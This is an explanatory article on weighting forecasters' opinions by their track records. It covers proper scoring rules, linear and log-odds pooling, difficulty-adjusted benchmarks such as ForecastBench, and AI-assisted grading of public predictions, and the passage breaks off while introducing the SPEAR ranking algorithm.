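# Weighting opinions by track record

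## What it means to weight opinions by track record

When several people, organisations or computer models give opinions on the same question, anyone who needs a single answer has to combine them. The simplest method is to average the opinions equally. Weighting by track record instead counts an opinion more if its source has been right more often. Researchers have studied this method in weather and economic forecasting, geopolitical forecasting tournaments and, more recently, groups of AI models.

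Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, imagine a meteorologist who must tell the governor of Florida how likely a hurricane is to hit Miami. She consults three weather models, which give probabilities of 10%, 25% and 70%. In their example she trusts the models equally, and the plain average is 35%. But if she had records of the models' earlier forecasts, she could give more weight to the most accurate one. If that was the model now at 70%, and she gave it half the weight and the other two a quarter each, the average would be about 44%. If she gave half the weight to the 10% model instead, because it had the best record, the average would be about 29%. The choice of weights could therefore decide whether the governor orders an evacuation, even though the three forecasts are the same in each case.

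A *source* is anyone or anything whose opinions go into the combination, such as a person, an organisation, a trader's account, or a statistical or AI model. An *endorsement* is a dated act by which a source backs a claim or an item. The endorsements here are stated probabilities, but votes, bookmarks and purchases also count. The *outcome* is the later fact that shows whether the endorsement was right, in this case whether the hurricane hits. A source's *track record* is its past endorsements together with the outcomes known so far, and its *weight* is its share of influence on the combined opinion. The *equal-weight average* ignores track records and gives each of m sources a weight of 1/m. It takes almost no computation, so it is the benchmark that any weighting has to beat.

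### Scoring a forecast

To decide which model has the best record, the meteorologist needs a score. The usual choice for a yes/no event is the Brier score:

Brier score = (p − x)²

Here p is the stated probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not, and a source that always answers 50% scores 0.25 on every question. The simplest summary of a track record is the average score over many questions.

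*Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) originally defined the score as the sum of the squared gaps for every category, including both rain and no rain. The score therefore runs from 0 to 2, and the 80% forecast scores 0.08 if it rains and 1.28 if it doesn't. The paper's example is a set of ten real rain forecasts that scored 0.19. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so a forecaster who could not tell the occasions apart could have scored no better than 0.42, by forecasting a 30% chance of rain every time.

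The main alternative is the logarithmic score, the natural logarithm of the probability that the source gave to what actually happened. Higher scores are better, and a perfect score is zero. The 80% forecast scores ln 0.8 = −0.22 if the event happens and ln 0.2 = −1.61 if it does not. The Brier and logarithmic scores differ most for forecasts near 0% or 100%. If an event happens that one source put at 1% and another at 0.1%, their Brier scores are nearly the same (0.980 and 0.998), while their logarithmic scores are −4.6 and −6.9. A source that gave the event 0% scores minus infinity, and its average stays at minus infinity however well it forecasts later. Neyman and Roughgarden treat the choice between the two scores as a value judgement about how much precision near 0 and 1 matters.

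Both scores are *proper*. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines a scoring rule as proper if a forecaster gets her best expected score by reporting what she actually believes, and strictly proper if no other forecast does as well. Eric Neyman's thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), gives an example of a bad rule that looks natural, which scores a source by the probability it gave to whatever happened. Under this rule, a source that believes an event is 80% likely has an expected score of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 if it reports 80%, but 0.80 if it reports 100%, so it does better by exaggerating.

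Under the Brier score, the same source expects a score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16 if it reports honestly. Reporting either 100% or 60% worsens that to 0.20. In general, a source that believes q and reports p expects a score of q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The first term reflects uncertainty the source cannot avoid, and the second is a penalty for misreporting, which is zero only when p equals q. The logarithmic score also favors honesty, with an expected score of −0.50 for an honest report, −0.59 for a report of 60%, and minus infinity for a report of 100%.

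Brier worried that forecasters who knew the verification system were "hedging" or "playing the system" rather than stating what they thought. An improper score also does damage when the source is a weather model, which has no incentive to game the score. If two models have the same information and one reports 80% while the other rounds up to 100%, the bad rule above would rank the second one first, and the weights would then favor the wrong model.

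### Two ways to combine probabilities

The first method is the weighted average of the probabilities themselves, which the literature calls the linear pool:

P = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₘpₘ

The weights are non-negative and add up to one. The second method, the logarithmic pool, takes the weighted average of the log-odds and converts the result back into a probability:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = w₁ ln(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) + … + wₘ ln(pₘ / (1 − pₘ))

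In the hurricane case the log-odds of 10%, 25% and 70% are −2.20, −1.10 and +0.85. With weights of a quarter, a quarter and a half they average −0.40, which corresponds to a probability of about 40%.

| Weights on the 10%, 25% and 70% models | Linear pool | Log-odds pool |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 35.0% | 30.7% |
| ¼, ¼, ½ | 43.8% | 40.1% |
| ½, ¼, ¼ | 28.8% | 23.8% |

The log-odds pool comes out lower in every row because 10% lies further from even odds than 70% does, and log-odds stretch the scale towards the ends. With more extreme opinions the gap becomes very large. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) gives the example of one source at 0.1% and another at 50%: the log-odds pool is about 3%, where the linear pool is about 25%. That is sensible if the first source has seen something decisive. If it is merely reckless, the log-odds pool has given it far more influence than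 its nominal half. (Log-odds also turn up in the weighting of plain yes/no votes, where they serve as the weights.)

Neyman and Roughgarden proved that each pool matches one of the two scores. The match depends on how much better a source with forecast p would score if the event happened than if it did not. Under the Brier score, with its sign flipped so that higher is better, this difference is 2p − 1. Under the logarithmic score it is ln(p / (1 − p)), which is the log-odds. The matching pool gives the forecast whose difference equals the weighted average of the sources' differences. This is the linear pool for the Brier score and the log-odds pool for the logarithmic score. So a person who has good reasons for using one of the scores has some reason to use the matching pool.

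When the weights add up to one, neither method can produce a figure outside the range of the opinions it combines, but the right answer sometimes lies outside that range. Neyman's thesis gives the example of a coin of unknown bias, with every bias equally likely. Two sources each see one flip land heads, and each correctly puts the chance of heads on the next flip at 2/3. The right combined answer is 2/3 if they saw the same flip, but 3/4 if they saw different flips, because they then have two pieces of evidence. The usual remedy is to push the pooled figure further from the starting point, which amounts to letting the weights add up to more than one.

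Most of these tools are decades old. Brier cited a 1906 article by W. E. Cooke called "Weighting Forecasts". I. J. Good introduced the logarithmic score in 1952, and the review *Forecast combinations* (2022) traces the linear pool back at least to Stone in 1961. In 1969 Bates and Granger proposed setting weights from the sources' past errors. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) recounts that in the 1970s proper scoring became a general method for assessing forecasts in meteorology, economics and psychology, and that Savage built a theory of subjective probability on it.

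### What has to be true for weights to help

Weighting by track record helps only if sources differ in skill and those differences last long enough for an old record to be useful on a new question. If the three weather models are equally good, the third one's better record is luck, and doubling its weight only adds noise.

Much of the evidence on both points comes from a tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Thousands of volunteers gave probabilities for geopolitical events. *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, by Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, reports large differences in skill among them. Each year the organisers picked out the top 2% as "superforecasters". These were the most accurate group by a wide margin, though they also worked in teams, which improves accuracy by itself. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions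 in Geopolitical Forecasting* reports that volunteers with better inductive and numerical reasoning, more open-minded thinking and more political knowledge forecast more accurately.

In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared forecasters' accuracy in one season with their accuracy in the next to see whether skill lasts. The correlation averaged 0.70 over three pairs of seasons. This probably overstates the persistence of skill a little, because their measure multiplies accuracy by the share of questions a person answered, so consistent participation also raises the correlation. Past accuracy correlated much more weakly, at 0.13, with how well a single forecast did against the crowd, partly because an event correctly given a 10% chance still happens one time in ten.

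A sound record may also not apply, because past performance may not represent the current task, as Su, Guo and Zhang (2026) warn in *Regularized Ensemble Forecasting for Learning Weights from Historical and Current Forecasts*. A weather model that did well on storms in the Gulf of Mexico may be no better than other models at forecasting a storm from the Atlantic.

The rival view is that a plain average already removes most of the error, so weighting adds little. This view rests partly on arithmetic. *Wisdom of crowds* (2020) describes the "diversity prediction theorem", by which the squared error of an average equals the average squared error of the individuals minus the variance of their estimates. In the hurricane case, the variance is 0.065. If the storm hits, the three models' Brier scores average 0.4875 and their equal-weight average scores 0.4225. If it misses, the figures are 0.1875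 and 0.1225. Averaging reduces the error by 0.065 either way, and the meteorologist doesn't need to look up past forecasts to get this gain.

The theorem does not guarantee that the average will beat the best source. If the storm hits, the 70% model alone scores 0.09 (lower is better), while the weighted figure of 44% scores 0.316, still well ahead of the plain average. If the storm misses, the weighted figure scores 0.191, which is worse than the plain average. Whether weighting helps depends on whether the track record is a guide to this storm.

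A good deal of evidence supports the rival view, that opinions should be weighted equally. In the IARPA data, Satopää and colleagues found that averaging the probabilities of untrained forecasters improved their expected Brier score by about 0.07 by reducing noise, and worsened it by about 0.02 by adding bias and losing information. *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* reports that, in surveys early in the pandemic, a linear pool of expert forecasts had a higher average skill ranking than any expert who took part regularly. Economists call the frequent success of equal weights the "forecast combination puzzle". *From Many Models, One* (2025) cites work by Elliott and Liao showing that, under realistic assumptions, the gain from even the best possible weights can be small, before counting any error in estimating them. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), which describes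 an AI forecasting system, similarly reports that averaging several independent forecasts was critical and that minor variations on the average added nothing meaningful.

Averaging cancels individual errors if they are independent and centred on the truth, but *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators* (2022) argues that they often are not, since people's estimates tend to be lopsided in a way that points to bias. An error that every source shares remains in any average, weighted or not. If only some sources share it, track records can help identify the ones that do not. Averaging also treats disagreement as noise, but Su and colleagues point out that an expert whose opinion is far from the crowd's may have private information. Past accuracy is one of the few ways to tell such an expert from someone who is mistaken.

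Good weights may reflect how much a forecaster's errors differ from the others' more than they reflect individual skill. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026), an algorithm learned weights for a group of language models, and these tracked how little each model's errors overlapped with the others' more closely than they tracked its own accuracy. Direct comparisons of weighted and plain averages have had mixed results. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026), one of the studies more favourable to weighting, pairs of AI forecasters matched or beat a stronger third one in 28% of cases when combined with learned weights, against 6% with equal weights.

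### Being right and being agreed with

A forecast that a hurricane will hit Miami can be checked against an event that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, but many endorsements can't. After someone bookmarks a paper or upvotes a post, all that happens is that other people come to like it too, or don't. A track record that treats this later popularity as the outcome, and credits whoever endorsed the item first, measures how well a source predicts what a community will approve of. A source can be very good at that and still be a poor guide to the world.

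Karvetski and colleagues found that approval of an explanation can have little to do with the accuracy of the forecast. In the last season of the IARPA tournament, forecasters on one platform rated the usefulness of written explanations from another, without seeing the accompanying probabilities. An explanation's average rating correlated 0.62 with the square root of its word count but only 0.07 with the accuracy of the forecast. Length had essentially no relation to accuracy. A source that backed long explanations early would therefore have scored well if judged by later approval, while knowing almost nothing about which forecasts were good. Ratings were more informative when averaged over all of a forecaster's explanations, correlating 0.40 with that person's accuracy.

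Another problem with judging sources by consensus is that their endorsements help produce it, whereas a hurricane forecast doesn't affect the hurricane. If a source with a large weight endorses a post, more people see the post and some of them endorse it too, so the source earns credit for a success it partly caused.

For some questions, such as whether a book will be a bestseller, popularity is the outcome, and sales figures settle it. For others, whether a community's agreement reflects an outcome depends on how the community reached it. If researchers accepted a finding because several laboratories repeated the experiment, the repetitions are the outcome, and the acceptance only reflects them. But there is still no outcome, however broad the agreement, if researchers accepted the finding because respected colleagues did.

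## Building records that can be compared

The three weather models in the hurricane example forecast the same storms, so their average scores are easy to compare. Most sources, however, choose which questions to address, and many never state a probability. To turn their statements into usable records, someone has to collect dated claims, define what would count as right, find the outcome, score each claim, and compare the score with other sources' scores on the same question.

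Forecasting platforms make the early steps easier by writing the question before anyone answers it. Metaculus, which scores thousands of volunteer forecasters, wants questions worded so that a community of readers could agree, both before and after the event, on whether the outcome meets the terms. Metaculus' *FAQ* gives "When will the United States collapse?" as an example of a poor question, and prefers one about the country's score in the Freedom in the World report for 2050. It also defines "before June 30" as before midnight UTC at the start of that day. If the terms still prove incomplete, a question can resolve as ambiguous, in which case no forecast on it counts as right or wrong.

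### Why raw averages mislead

Suppose source A has an average Brier score of 0.04 on questions where the crowd averaged 0.05, and source B has an average of 0.18 on questions where the crowd averaged 0.25. Lower is better, so A has the better score, but B beat the crowd by a wider margin.

| Source | Own Brier score | Crowd's score on the same questions | Improvement on the crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
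| A | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| B | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.07 |

A crowd score of 0.25 is no better than answering 50% every time, so B did well on questions where the crowd did poorly. A answered questions that nearly everyone got right. Weighting by raw score would give A more influence, while weighting by score relative to the crowd would give B more.

Sources also have some control over how hard their questions are. Bo, Budescu and colleagues (2017) point out in *An IRT forecasting model* that people tend to forecast events in their own field or events that look easy, which makes them appear more expert than they are. A raw score gives as much credit for a correct 90% forecast that the best team in a league will beat the worst as for a correct 90% forecast on a game between equal teams.

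None of this matters if every source answers every question, because subtracting the crowd's score then changes every source's average by the same amount and leaves the ranking unchanged. *Beyond Brier*, a 2026 preprint, makes this point with data from ForecastBench, a benchmark that scores AI models on real-world forecasts. In its account, a per-question reference changes the ranking only because forecasters answered different questions.

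Improvement on the crowd can be measured as an absolute amount or as a share of the largest possible improvement. A improved by 0.01 out of a possible 0.05, or 20%, and B improved by 0.07 out of a possible 0.25, or 28%, so B leads on both measures. If B had scored 0.21, its improvement of 0.04 would still have been larger than A's, but only 16% of what was possible. Whoever builds the record has to decide which measure counts as skill.

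### Baseline and peer scores

Metaculus publishes two scores, both built on the logarithmic score, and they answer different questions about a forecaster. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* defines the baseline score as a comparison with chance, scaled so that a forecast of 50% on a yes/no question earns 0 and a perfect forecast earns 100. The peer score is a comparison with everyone else who answered. If p is the probability a forecaster gave to what actually happened, then for yes/no questions:

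Baseline score = 100 × (1 + log₂ p)

Peer score = 100 × (ln p − the average of ln p among the other forecasters)

The three hurricane models would score as follows:

| Model's forecast | Baseline, storm hits | Peer, storm hits | Baseline, storm misses | Peer, storm misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −232 | −143 | +85 | +64 |
| 25% | −100 | −6 | +58 | +37 |
| 70% | +49 | +149 | −74 | −101 |

Peer scores on a question always add up to zero. If the storm hits, the 25% model does much worse than chance, but its peer score is close to zero because it does about as well as the other two on average.

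The baseline score ignores difficulty, since it compares every forecast with the same 50%. Metaculus says this starting point is easy to beat, and that it wanted a score users can reliably raise with time, effort and skill. One of its leaderboards ranks people by the sum of their baseline scores, which Metaculus says favours those who forecast on many questions. Another ranks them by the average of their peer scores, which it says suits people who research a few questions deeply. The peer average is more useful for setting weights, because the sum partly measures how much work someone has done.

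The peer score has its own weakness, which is that it depends on who else turned up. A forecaster who averages +20 against beginners may be worse than one who averages 0 against professionals. It also rewards copying. The crowd's median forecast beats most of the individuals in it, so it has a positive peer score, and anyone who repeats it gets a decent record too. Metaculus hides the median at the start of many tournament questions for this reason. A copier is a bad candidate for a large weight, since its opinion is already in the pool. Comparing each source with the crowd's combined forecast, instead of with the average individual, would give the copier roughly zero. (Metaculus also averages both scores over the time a question is open, which affects how much early forecasts earn.)

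### Adjusting for difficulty

Another approach is to estimate how hard each question was and correct for it. ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs, first ranked forecasters by raw Brier scores. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, explain that this broke down once people and models were answering different sets of questions. They replaced it with a difficulty-adjusted Brier score. For a question taken from a prediction market, the difficulty is the squared error of the market's own price. For a question generated from a dataset, they fit a statistical model that splits each score into one part for the forecaster and another for the question:

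Score = forecaster's effect + question's effect + error

The ranking uses the forecaster's effect. The institute tested the adjustment on simulated forecasters, whose true skill it knew. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an audit of the benchmark, reports that the adjusted score had a rank correlation of 0.91 with true skill, against 0.81 for the peer score and 0.64 for the raw Brier score. The people who designed the adjustment also ran these simulations, but the gap between the raw Brier score and the other two is large.

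Comparing forecasters with the market price also exposes copying. Many of the AI models are given a market price in their instructions, and Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. Such a model looks excellent on its raw score because markets are accurate. In August 2026 Dominus compared 527 forecasters with the market, and 442 did significantly worse than its price. The superforecasters' median was one of only two entries that came close to beating the market convincingly, with a Brier score of 0.083 on 57 questions where the market scored 0.100.

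The date of the reference price matters too. ForecastBench measures difficulty with the price on the day forecasts are due, but shows forecasters a price from ten days earlier. Dominus calculates that the newer price has a Brier score of 0.077 and the older one 0.084. A model that copies the price it was shown scores slightly below zero only because that price is older.

A more serious objection is that subtracting the market's error doesn't fully correct for difficulty, because forecasters tend to do better relative to the market on harder questions. Dominus found that when the market's Brier score rises by 0.10, the average forecaster's rises by only about 0.067, so a forecaster who happens to get questions that much harder gains 0.033 without being more skilled. That is nearly twice the superforecasters' margin over the market. However, correcting for the superforecasters' mix of questions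 moved their score by only 0.0006.

The adjustment also gets weaker as sources share fewer questions. The superforecasters answered in July 2024, before GPT-4.5 existed, and the two shared no questions. They can be compared only through a chain of other models that overlap with both. The institute reported in July 2026 that AI models had probably reached parity with superforecasters. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* had objected that April that such comparisons are extrapolated rather than head-to-head. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' services, but its description is accurate.

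The alternative is to have sources answer the same questions. Metaculus did this by asking professional forecasters to answer some of the questions it had set for AI systems (*AI forecasting in 2026*, 2026). A team of professionals outscored a team of the best bots in each of the four quarters from mid-2024 to mid-2025, although the margin in one quarter could have been due to chance. Using the same questions removes the need to adjust for difficulty, but it takes up experts' time, and the results go out of date quickly because AI models are improving so fast.

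### Item-response models

Examiners faced the same problem long ago, because students who sit different papers still need comparable marks. Their solution was item response theory, which estimates the ability of the students and the properties of the questions together. In its common form, the chance that a person answers a question correctly is:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the person's ability, b is the question's difficulty on the same scale, and a is the question's *discrimination*, or how sharply it separates strong people from weak ones. If b = 0, a person of average ability (θ = 0) has a 50% chance of answering correctly whatever a is. Someone one standard deviation better has an 88% chance if a is 2 but only a 57% chance if a is 0.3, so a right answer is weak evidence of ability when a is low.

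Bo and colleagues adapted this to probability forecasts. They rounded each forecast to one of six values from 0 to 1 and modelled the chance of each possible Brier score. A forecaster's estimated expertise then depends on a weighted sum of Brier scores, with more weight on more discriminating questions.

They tried it on the IARPA tournament, using 241 very active forecasters and 157 events. Of these forecasters, 130 took part again the following year. The expertise estimates explained 39% of the variation in their new Brier scores, and their old average Brier scores explained 37%. This is a small gain for a much more complicated method. But these forecasters had answered nearly all the same questions, which is when question difficulty matters least, so the test provides little evidence about sources with patchy records.

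The evidence on patchy records comes from a simulation of 300 artificial forecasters. Their estimated expertise correlated 0.97 with their true expertise when the data were complete, and 0.85 when 80% of the forecasts were missing and the gaps depended on skill. However, the researchers generated the forecasts from the same model they then fitted, so the simulation shows that the model can cope with gaps if its assumptions are correct, but doesn't test those assumptions.

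The model also gives little weight to surprises. It fitted 22 of the 157 events poorly, and these had low discrimination. They included 13 of the 32 events in which the status quo changed, but only 7 of the 120 in which it held. Discounting such events makes sense if nobody could have predicted them, but it is less attractive if the aim is to find sources that notice change.

All of this assumes that the questions test a single skill. In an example from Bo and colleagues, some financial analysts cover carmakers and others cover telecoms companies. If no analyst covers both, the scores can't show whether one industry is easier to predict or its analysts are better. The model can still produce a ranking, but only by assuming that the two groups are equally good on average.

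### Choices that change the ranking

A scoring system needs a rule for questions that a source skips. In its tournaments, Metaculus gives a skipped question a peer score of zero, as if the source had done as well as the average participant. ForecastBench substitutes a forecast of 50%, according to Dominus, and lists only models that have answered at least 95% of the questions. A 50% forecast always scores 0.25, so a source that skips a question does 0.20 worse than a crowd that scored 0.05 on it, but no worse than a crowd that scored 0.25. Without the 95% rule, a source could protect its record by skipping hard questions.

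Adding up scores can also rank sources differently from averaging them. A source that averages +10 on 20 questions totals 200, while one that averages +4 on 100 questions totals 400. *Challenges in evaluating forecaster performance*, a 2020 essay, compares Alice, who starts out forecasting badly but becomes good and prolific, with Bob, who is brilliant but soon leaves. A platform may have good reason to reward Alice more, but someone who needs one accurate answer would rather have Bob's. The average is the better guide for that purpose, if it covers enough questions to rule out luck.

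Related questions can make one good call look like several, so a record that doesn't correct for them will seem to contain more evidence than it does. Metaculus allows groups of questions, such as whether something will happen by 2025, by 2026 and by 2027, and scores each separately. A source that correctly expected a long delay is then right three times for one belief. If the same uncertainty is posed as a single multiple-choice question, the source gets one score. In tournaments, Metaculus can reduce the weight of questions that are highly correlated with others.

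A single record can also hide differences between topics. On ForecastBench, Bastani and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3 was the best AI model on questions generated from datasets, while GPT-4.5 was the best on market questions, where it was mostly copying. The overall score weights the two types equally, so the superforecasters' 57 market questions count as much as their 521 dataset questions. Different weights could change the overall ranking. Separate records for each topic avoid this problem and are more relevant to a new question, but each is based on fewer outcomes.

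### Records built from public statements

Many of the most influential sources never use a forecasting platform. Politicians, executives and commentators make their predictions in interviews, articles and podcasts, usually without a probability and often without a date.

In 2022 Arb Research needed around eight person-weeks to score the predictions of three science fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Collecting the data took five of them. According to a summary on the blog Cold Takes, Arb gathered 475 files covering about a third of the writers' non-fiction and searched them for predictions. Most of the predictions had no clear date, so Arb generally assumed the average time horizon of the same author's dated predictions.

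The researchers couldn't use the Brier score because the predictions had no probabilities. Instead, they marked each prediction 0 if it was clearly wrong, 1 if it was ambiguous or a near miss, and 2 if it was clearly right. They then multiplied this mark by a difficulty rating from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (prescient, with no trend to go on). This gives some credit for hard questions, but it doesn't reward honesty as a proper score does. A safe statement of something everyone knows earns 2 × 1 = 2. A wild guess with a 30% chance of being right earns 10 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, which is 3 on average. Because a wrong prediction scores 0 whatever its difficulty, forecasters can raise their average score by guessing boldly.

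Forecasters also benefit from being vague. *Tracking expert influential predictions about AI*, a proposal for a public database of experts' records, argues that the lack of scoring rewards vague predictions and discourages clear ones. A vague prediction also leaves the grader to decide what it meant. For example, in 2021 the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo wrote a scenario in which hype about AI chatbots begins to fade by 2024. *Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025), which graded the scenario on Arb's scale, listed this among the scenario's least accurate predictions, but a reader commented that it seemed completely right.

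Sources can also influence which claims enter the record. Dan Luu writes in *Futurist predictions* that poor predictors often pick out a few past predictions that came true, or sounded roughly as if they had, and use them to sell the next batch. Having someone else choose the claims, preferably at random, avoids this. Choosing which people to examine raises the same problem. In the discussion under *Whose track record of AI predictions would you like to see?*, one reader warned against concentrating on people already famous for their AI predictions and said he wouldn't cite a cherry-picked comparison to a policymaker.

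Some sources publish their own records. The State of AI Report's *Predictions* page covers 78 predictions made in the annual report since 2018, of which its authors have graded 69. They publish a reason for every verdict, so that anyone can dispute it. They also give two accuracy figures, one that counts only full hits and another that gives half credit for predictions that were right in direction but missed a specific condition. For example, five hits, two partial hits and three misses would give 50% and 60%. Publishing both figures is sensible, but the authors are still grading their own predictions.

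### Scoring public statements with AI

Language models could do much of this work more cheaply. The research organisation Forethought sketched how in December 2025, in a section on "reliability tracking" in Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025). The proposed tool would be a browser widget that shows how reliable a public figure's past statements have been. It would work in this order:

1. Compile a database of the person's public statements.
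2. Sample specific claims from it and record their dates.
3. Classify each claim as a fact, a prediction or a promise.
4. Score it with a language model, which checks facts against primary sources, predictions against later events, and promises against whether the person kept them on time.
5. Aggregate the scores into a rating for each type of claim, with the details open to inspection.

Forethought estimates that evaluating one claim might take thousands of tokens (the units of text that AI companies charge for), and that a meaningful record might need hundreds to tens of thousands of claims. It estimates that assessing one person would cost between a few cents and hundreds of dollars. It also assumes a price of one to ten cents per thousand tokens. At that price, 500 claims at 3,000 tokens each would cost between $15 and $150, so getting the cost down to a few cents would require cheaper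 models or a very small sample. Even the high figure is far less than eight person-weeks of work would cost, and many readers could share the result.

For vague claims, Forethought suggests averaging the score over the plausible interpretations. If a grader gives 40% weight to a reading that makes Kokotajlo right about hype and 60% to one that makes him wrong, the prediction scores 0.4. Averaging is fairer than picking one reading, but it still lets a source avoid a clear failure by being vague, and the grader has to make up the percentages. For disputed facts, the tool could mark the claim as controversial, or users could name the authorities they trust. Users who trust different authorities would see different records for the same person.

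Forethought also expects people to respond to the ratings by saying only dull things or by deleting claims that have aged badly. It proposes measuring separately who makes interesting claims and who deletes claims. The tool can detect a deletion only if it saved a copy beforehand, so records that go back many years will be incomplete. Forethought thinks the social obstacles are bigger than the technical ones. Unreliable sources will attack the tool's credibility, and some may sue. Forethought proposes to answer both with a method that outsiders can audit.

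Forethought says accuracy problems could very likely be made small enough to get a meaningful signal. The measurements so far come from small tests of older models. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer gave OpenAI's o1 a newspaper article by Asimov. The model found 10 of the 14 predictions that Arb's readers had found. It gave 7 of those 10 the same score as Arb, after Spicer had adjusted the prompt to bring the scores closer. The number of predictions it extracted varied between 12 and 17 across runs.

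The evaluation of Kokotajlo's scenario also tested o3-mini. The model extracted 29 predictions, of which the human evaluator judged 23 valid, including two he had missed. Its errors included merging several claims into one and inventing a date. It was much worse at grading. On a scale from 0 to 2, its marks for the predictions about 2022 and 2023 differed from his by 0.75 on average. Marking every prediction as right would have been off by only 0.47, since most of them had come true. o3-mini had no web search and is far behind the models of late 2026, so these figures probably understate what a current system could do. They suggest that finding claims is easier than judging them, and that a grader should beat a trivial rule before anyone relies on its marks.

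By 2026 people were running such systems at a larger scale. Crene's *I track 420 prediction sources with AI. Here's the open-source framework* describes a platform that uses four language models to follow predictions in technology, finance and politics. But covering many sources is not evidence that the platform's grades are right.

Forethought's five steps also leave out the comparison with other sources. A politician who predicts only what everyone expects would get an excellent rating, for the same reason that source A looked better than source B. Rewarding interesting claims helps a little, but someone has to judge which claims are interesting. A market price from the day of the statement would be a better reference, because it records how likely the event seemed at the time.

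*Podcast Predictions Retrospective* (2026) tried something close to this by matching predictions from podcasts to prediction markets on the same events. By the time of the analysis, the price had moved towards the speaker's view in 13 of 31 cases, and the average move was 4.9 cents against the speaker, on contracts that pay a dollar if the event happens. With 31 predictions, this could easily be bad luck, and a price change doesn't show whether a prediction came true. But speakers couldn't have scored well by predicting the obvious, because the price would already have been close to a dollar.

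## Giving credit for being right early

A forecast that a hurricane will hit Miami is worth more a week before landfall than the night before, when every weather model agrees. The early forecast leaves time to act, and it is better evidence of skill because the source had less information and fewer forecasts to copy. The late forecast may be just as accurate, but the governor already knows the answer by then, and the source could have copied it from others.

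Copying is a bigger problem for endorsements that carry no probability, such as bookmarks and purchases. In *Identification and modeling of discoverers in online social systems*, Medo, Mariani and colleagues (2015) simulated a community in which some users choose items for their quality and the rest choose whatever is already popular. Both groups collected items of similar quality, because the second group copied the first. Of the 50 users with the best collections, 70% were copiers. An observer could tell who had discovered the items only from the order in which people chose them.

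### Averaging a score over a question's life

Many forecasting platforms deal with timing by scoring a forecast for each day that it stands and averaging the daily scores. Suppose a yes/no question is open for 100 days and the event happens. Source A says 80% throughout, for a daily Brier score of 0.04. Source B says nothing for 90 days and then 95% for the last ten, for a daily score of 0.0025. Which of them has the better record depends on the score that B gets for the missing days:

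| Rule for B's first 90 days | A's average | B's average | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 0.040 | 0.003 | B |
| Fill in a forecast of 50% | 0.040 | 0.225 | A |
| Fill in the worst possible error | 0.040 | 0.900 | A |
| Fill in the crowd's forecast, which was 60% | 0.040 | 0.144 | A |
| Fill in the crowd's forecast, which was 85% | 0.040 | 0.021 | B |

Schuler, Murmann and Beisemann (2020), in *A Note on Improving the Measurement of the Quality of Forecasts*, describe the first rule as the one used in published research by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and her colleagues. They point out that it ignores timing, so two people who both say 75% get the same score even if one said it earlier. Metaculus gives a score of zero for each day before a source's first forecast, as it does for skipped tournament questions. On its baseline score, this is the same as filling in 50%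 for those days.

Filling in the crowd's forecast is the most useful rule for setting weights, because A then leads only if it was ahead of the crowd. With these numbers, A has the better score if the crowd was below about 79% for the first 90 days. If the crowd was at 85%, A was less accurate for three months than a forecast anyone could have copied. Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, uses a version of this rule. It averages the daily gap between a forecaster's Brier score and the median forecaster's, then multiplies the result by the share of days on which the person had a forecast. A market price has a similar effect, since a Polymarket trader who buys at 30 cents gains more from being right than one who buys at 90.

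Schuler and colleagues object to how the Good Judgment Open score treats early mistakes. In their example, two people put 25% on an event that happens, one of them for two days and the other only for the second day. Their scores are 0.50 and 0.25, where lower is better, so the person who forecast earlier gets twice the penalty. Schuler and colleagues think this is backwards, because that person had less information. Their alternative weights each day's error by the square root of the day's number, so that later errors count for more, and fills in missing days with the worst possible error. The early forecaster then does better, with 1.13 against 1.49. But under this rule any forecast scores better than no forecast, even a forecast of 1% for something that happens. The score therefore partly measures participation, which may suit a tournament but is a poor basis for weighting opinions.

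Questions that end early cause another problem. Suppose a question is open for two years, and a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that the event will happen at the end of the first year and no chance that it will happen later. If the average stops when the answer is known, her first-year forecast makes up her whole score if the event happens but only half of it if the event doesn't. Her best report under a proper score is then

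0.2 × 1 / (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × ½) = 33%

even though she believes 20%. Metaculus avoids this by averaging up to the scheduled closing date and giving zero for the days after an early resolution. The first year then counts for half of the score either way, and her best report is 20% again. The general rule is that the weight on each day has to be fixed in advance. The price is that people who correctly expect an early event get a surprisingly small score.

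Metaculus can also give extra weight to the opening period, in which it hides the crowd's median forecast. If that period counts for half, a forecaster who waits to see the median gets credit for covering at most half of the question, however short the hidden period was. (Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X, also has a time limit on the ratings that count.)

### Crediting whoever came first

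A bookmark has no daily score to average, but it does have a date. Noll, Au Yeung and colleagues (2009), in *Telling Experts from Spammers*, used those dates to rank people on Delicious, a website where users publicly saved web pages and labelled them with tags. Their algorithm, SPEAR, ranks the users of one tag, such as "photography", on the assumption that experts save good pages and save them before other people do. It works as follows:

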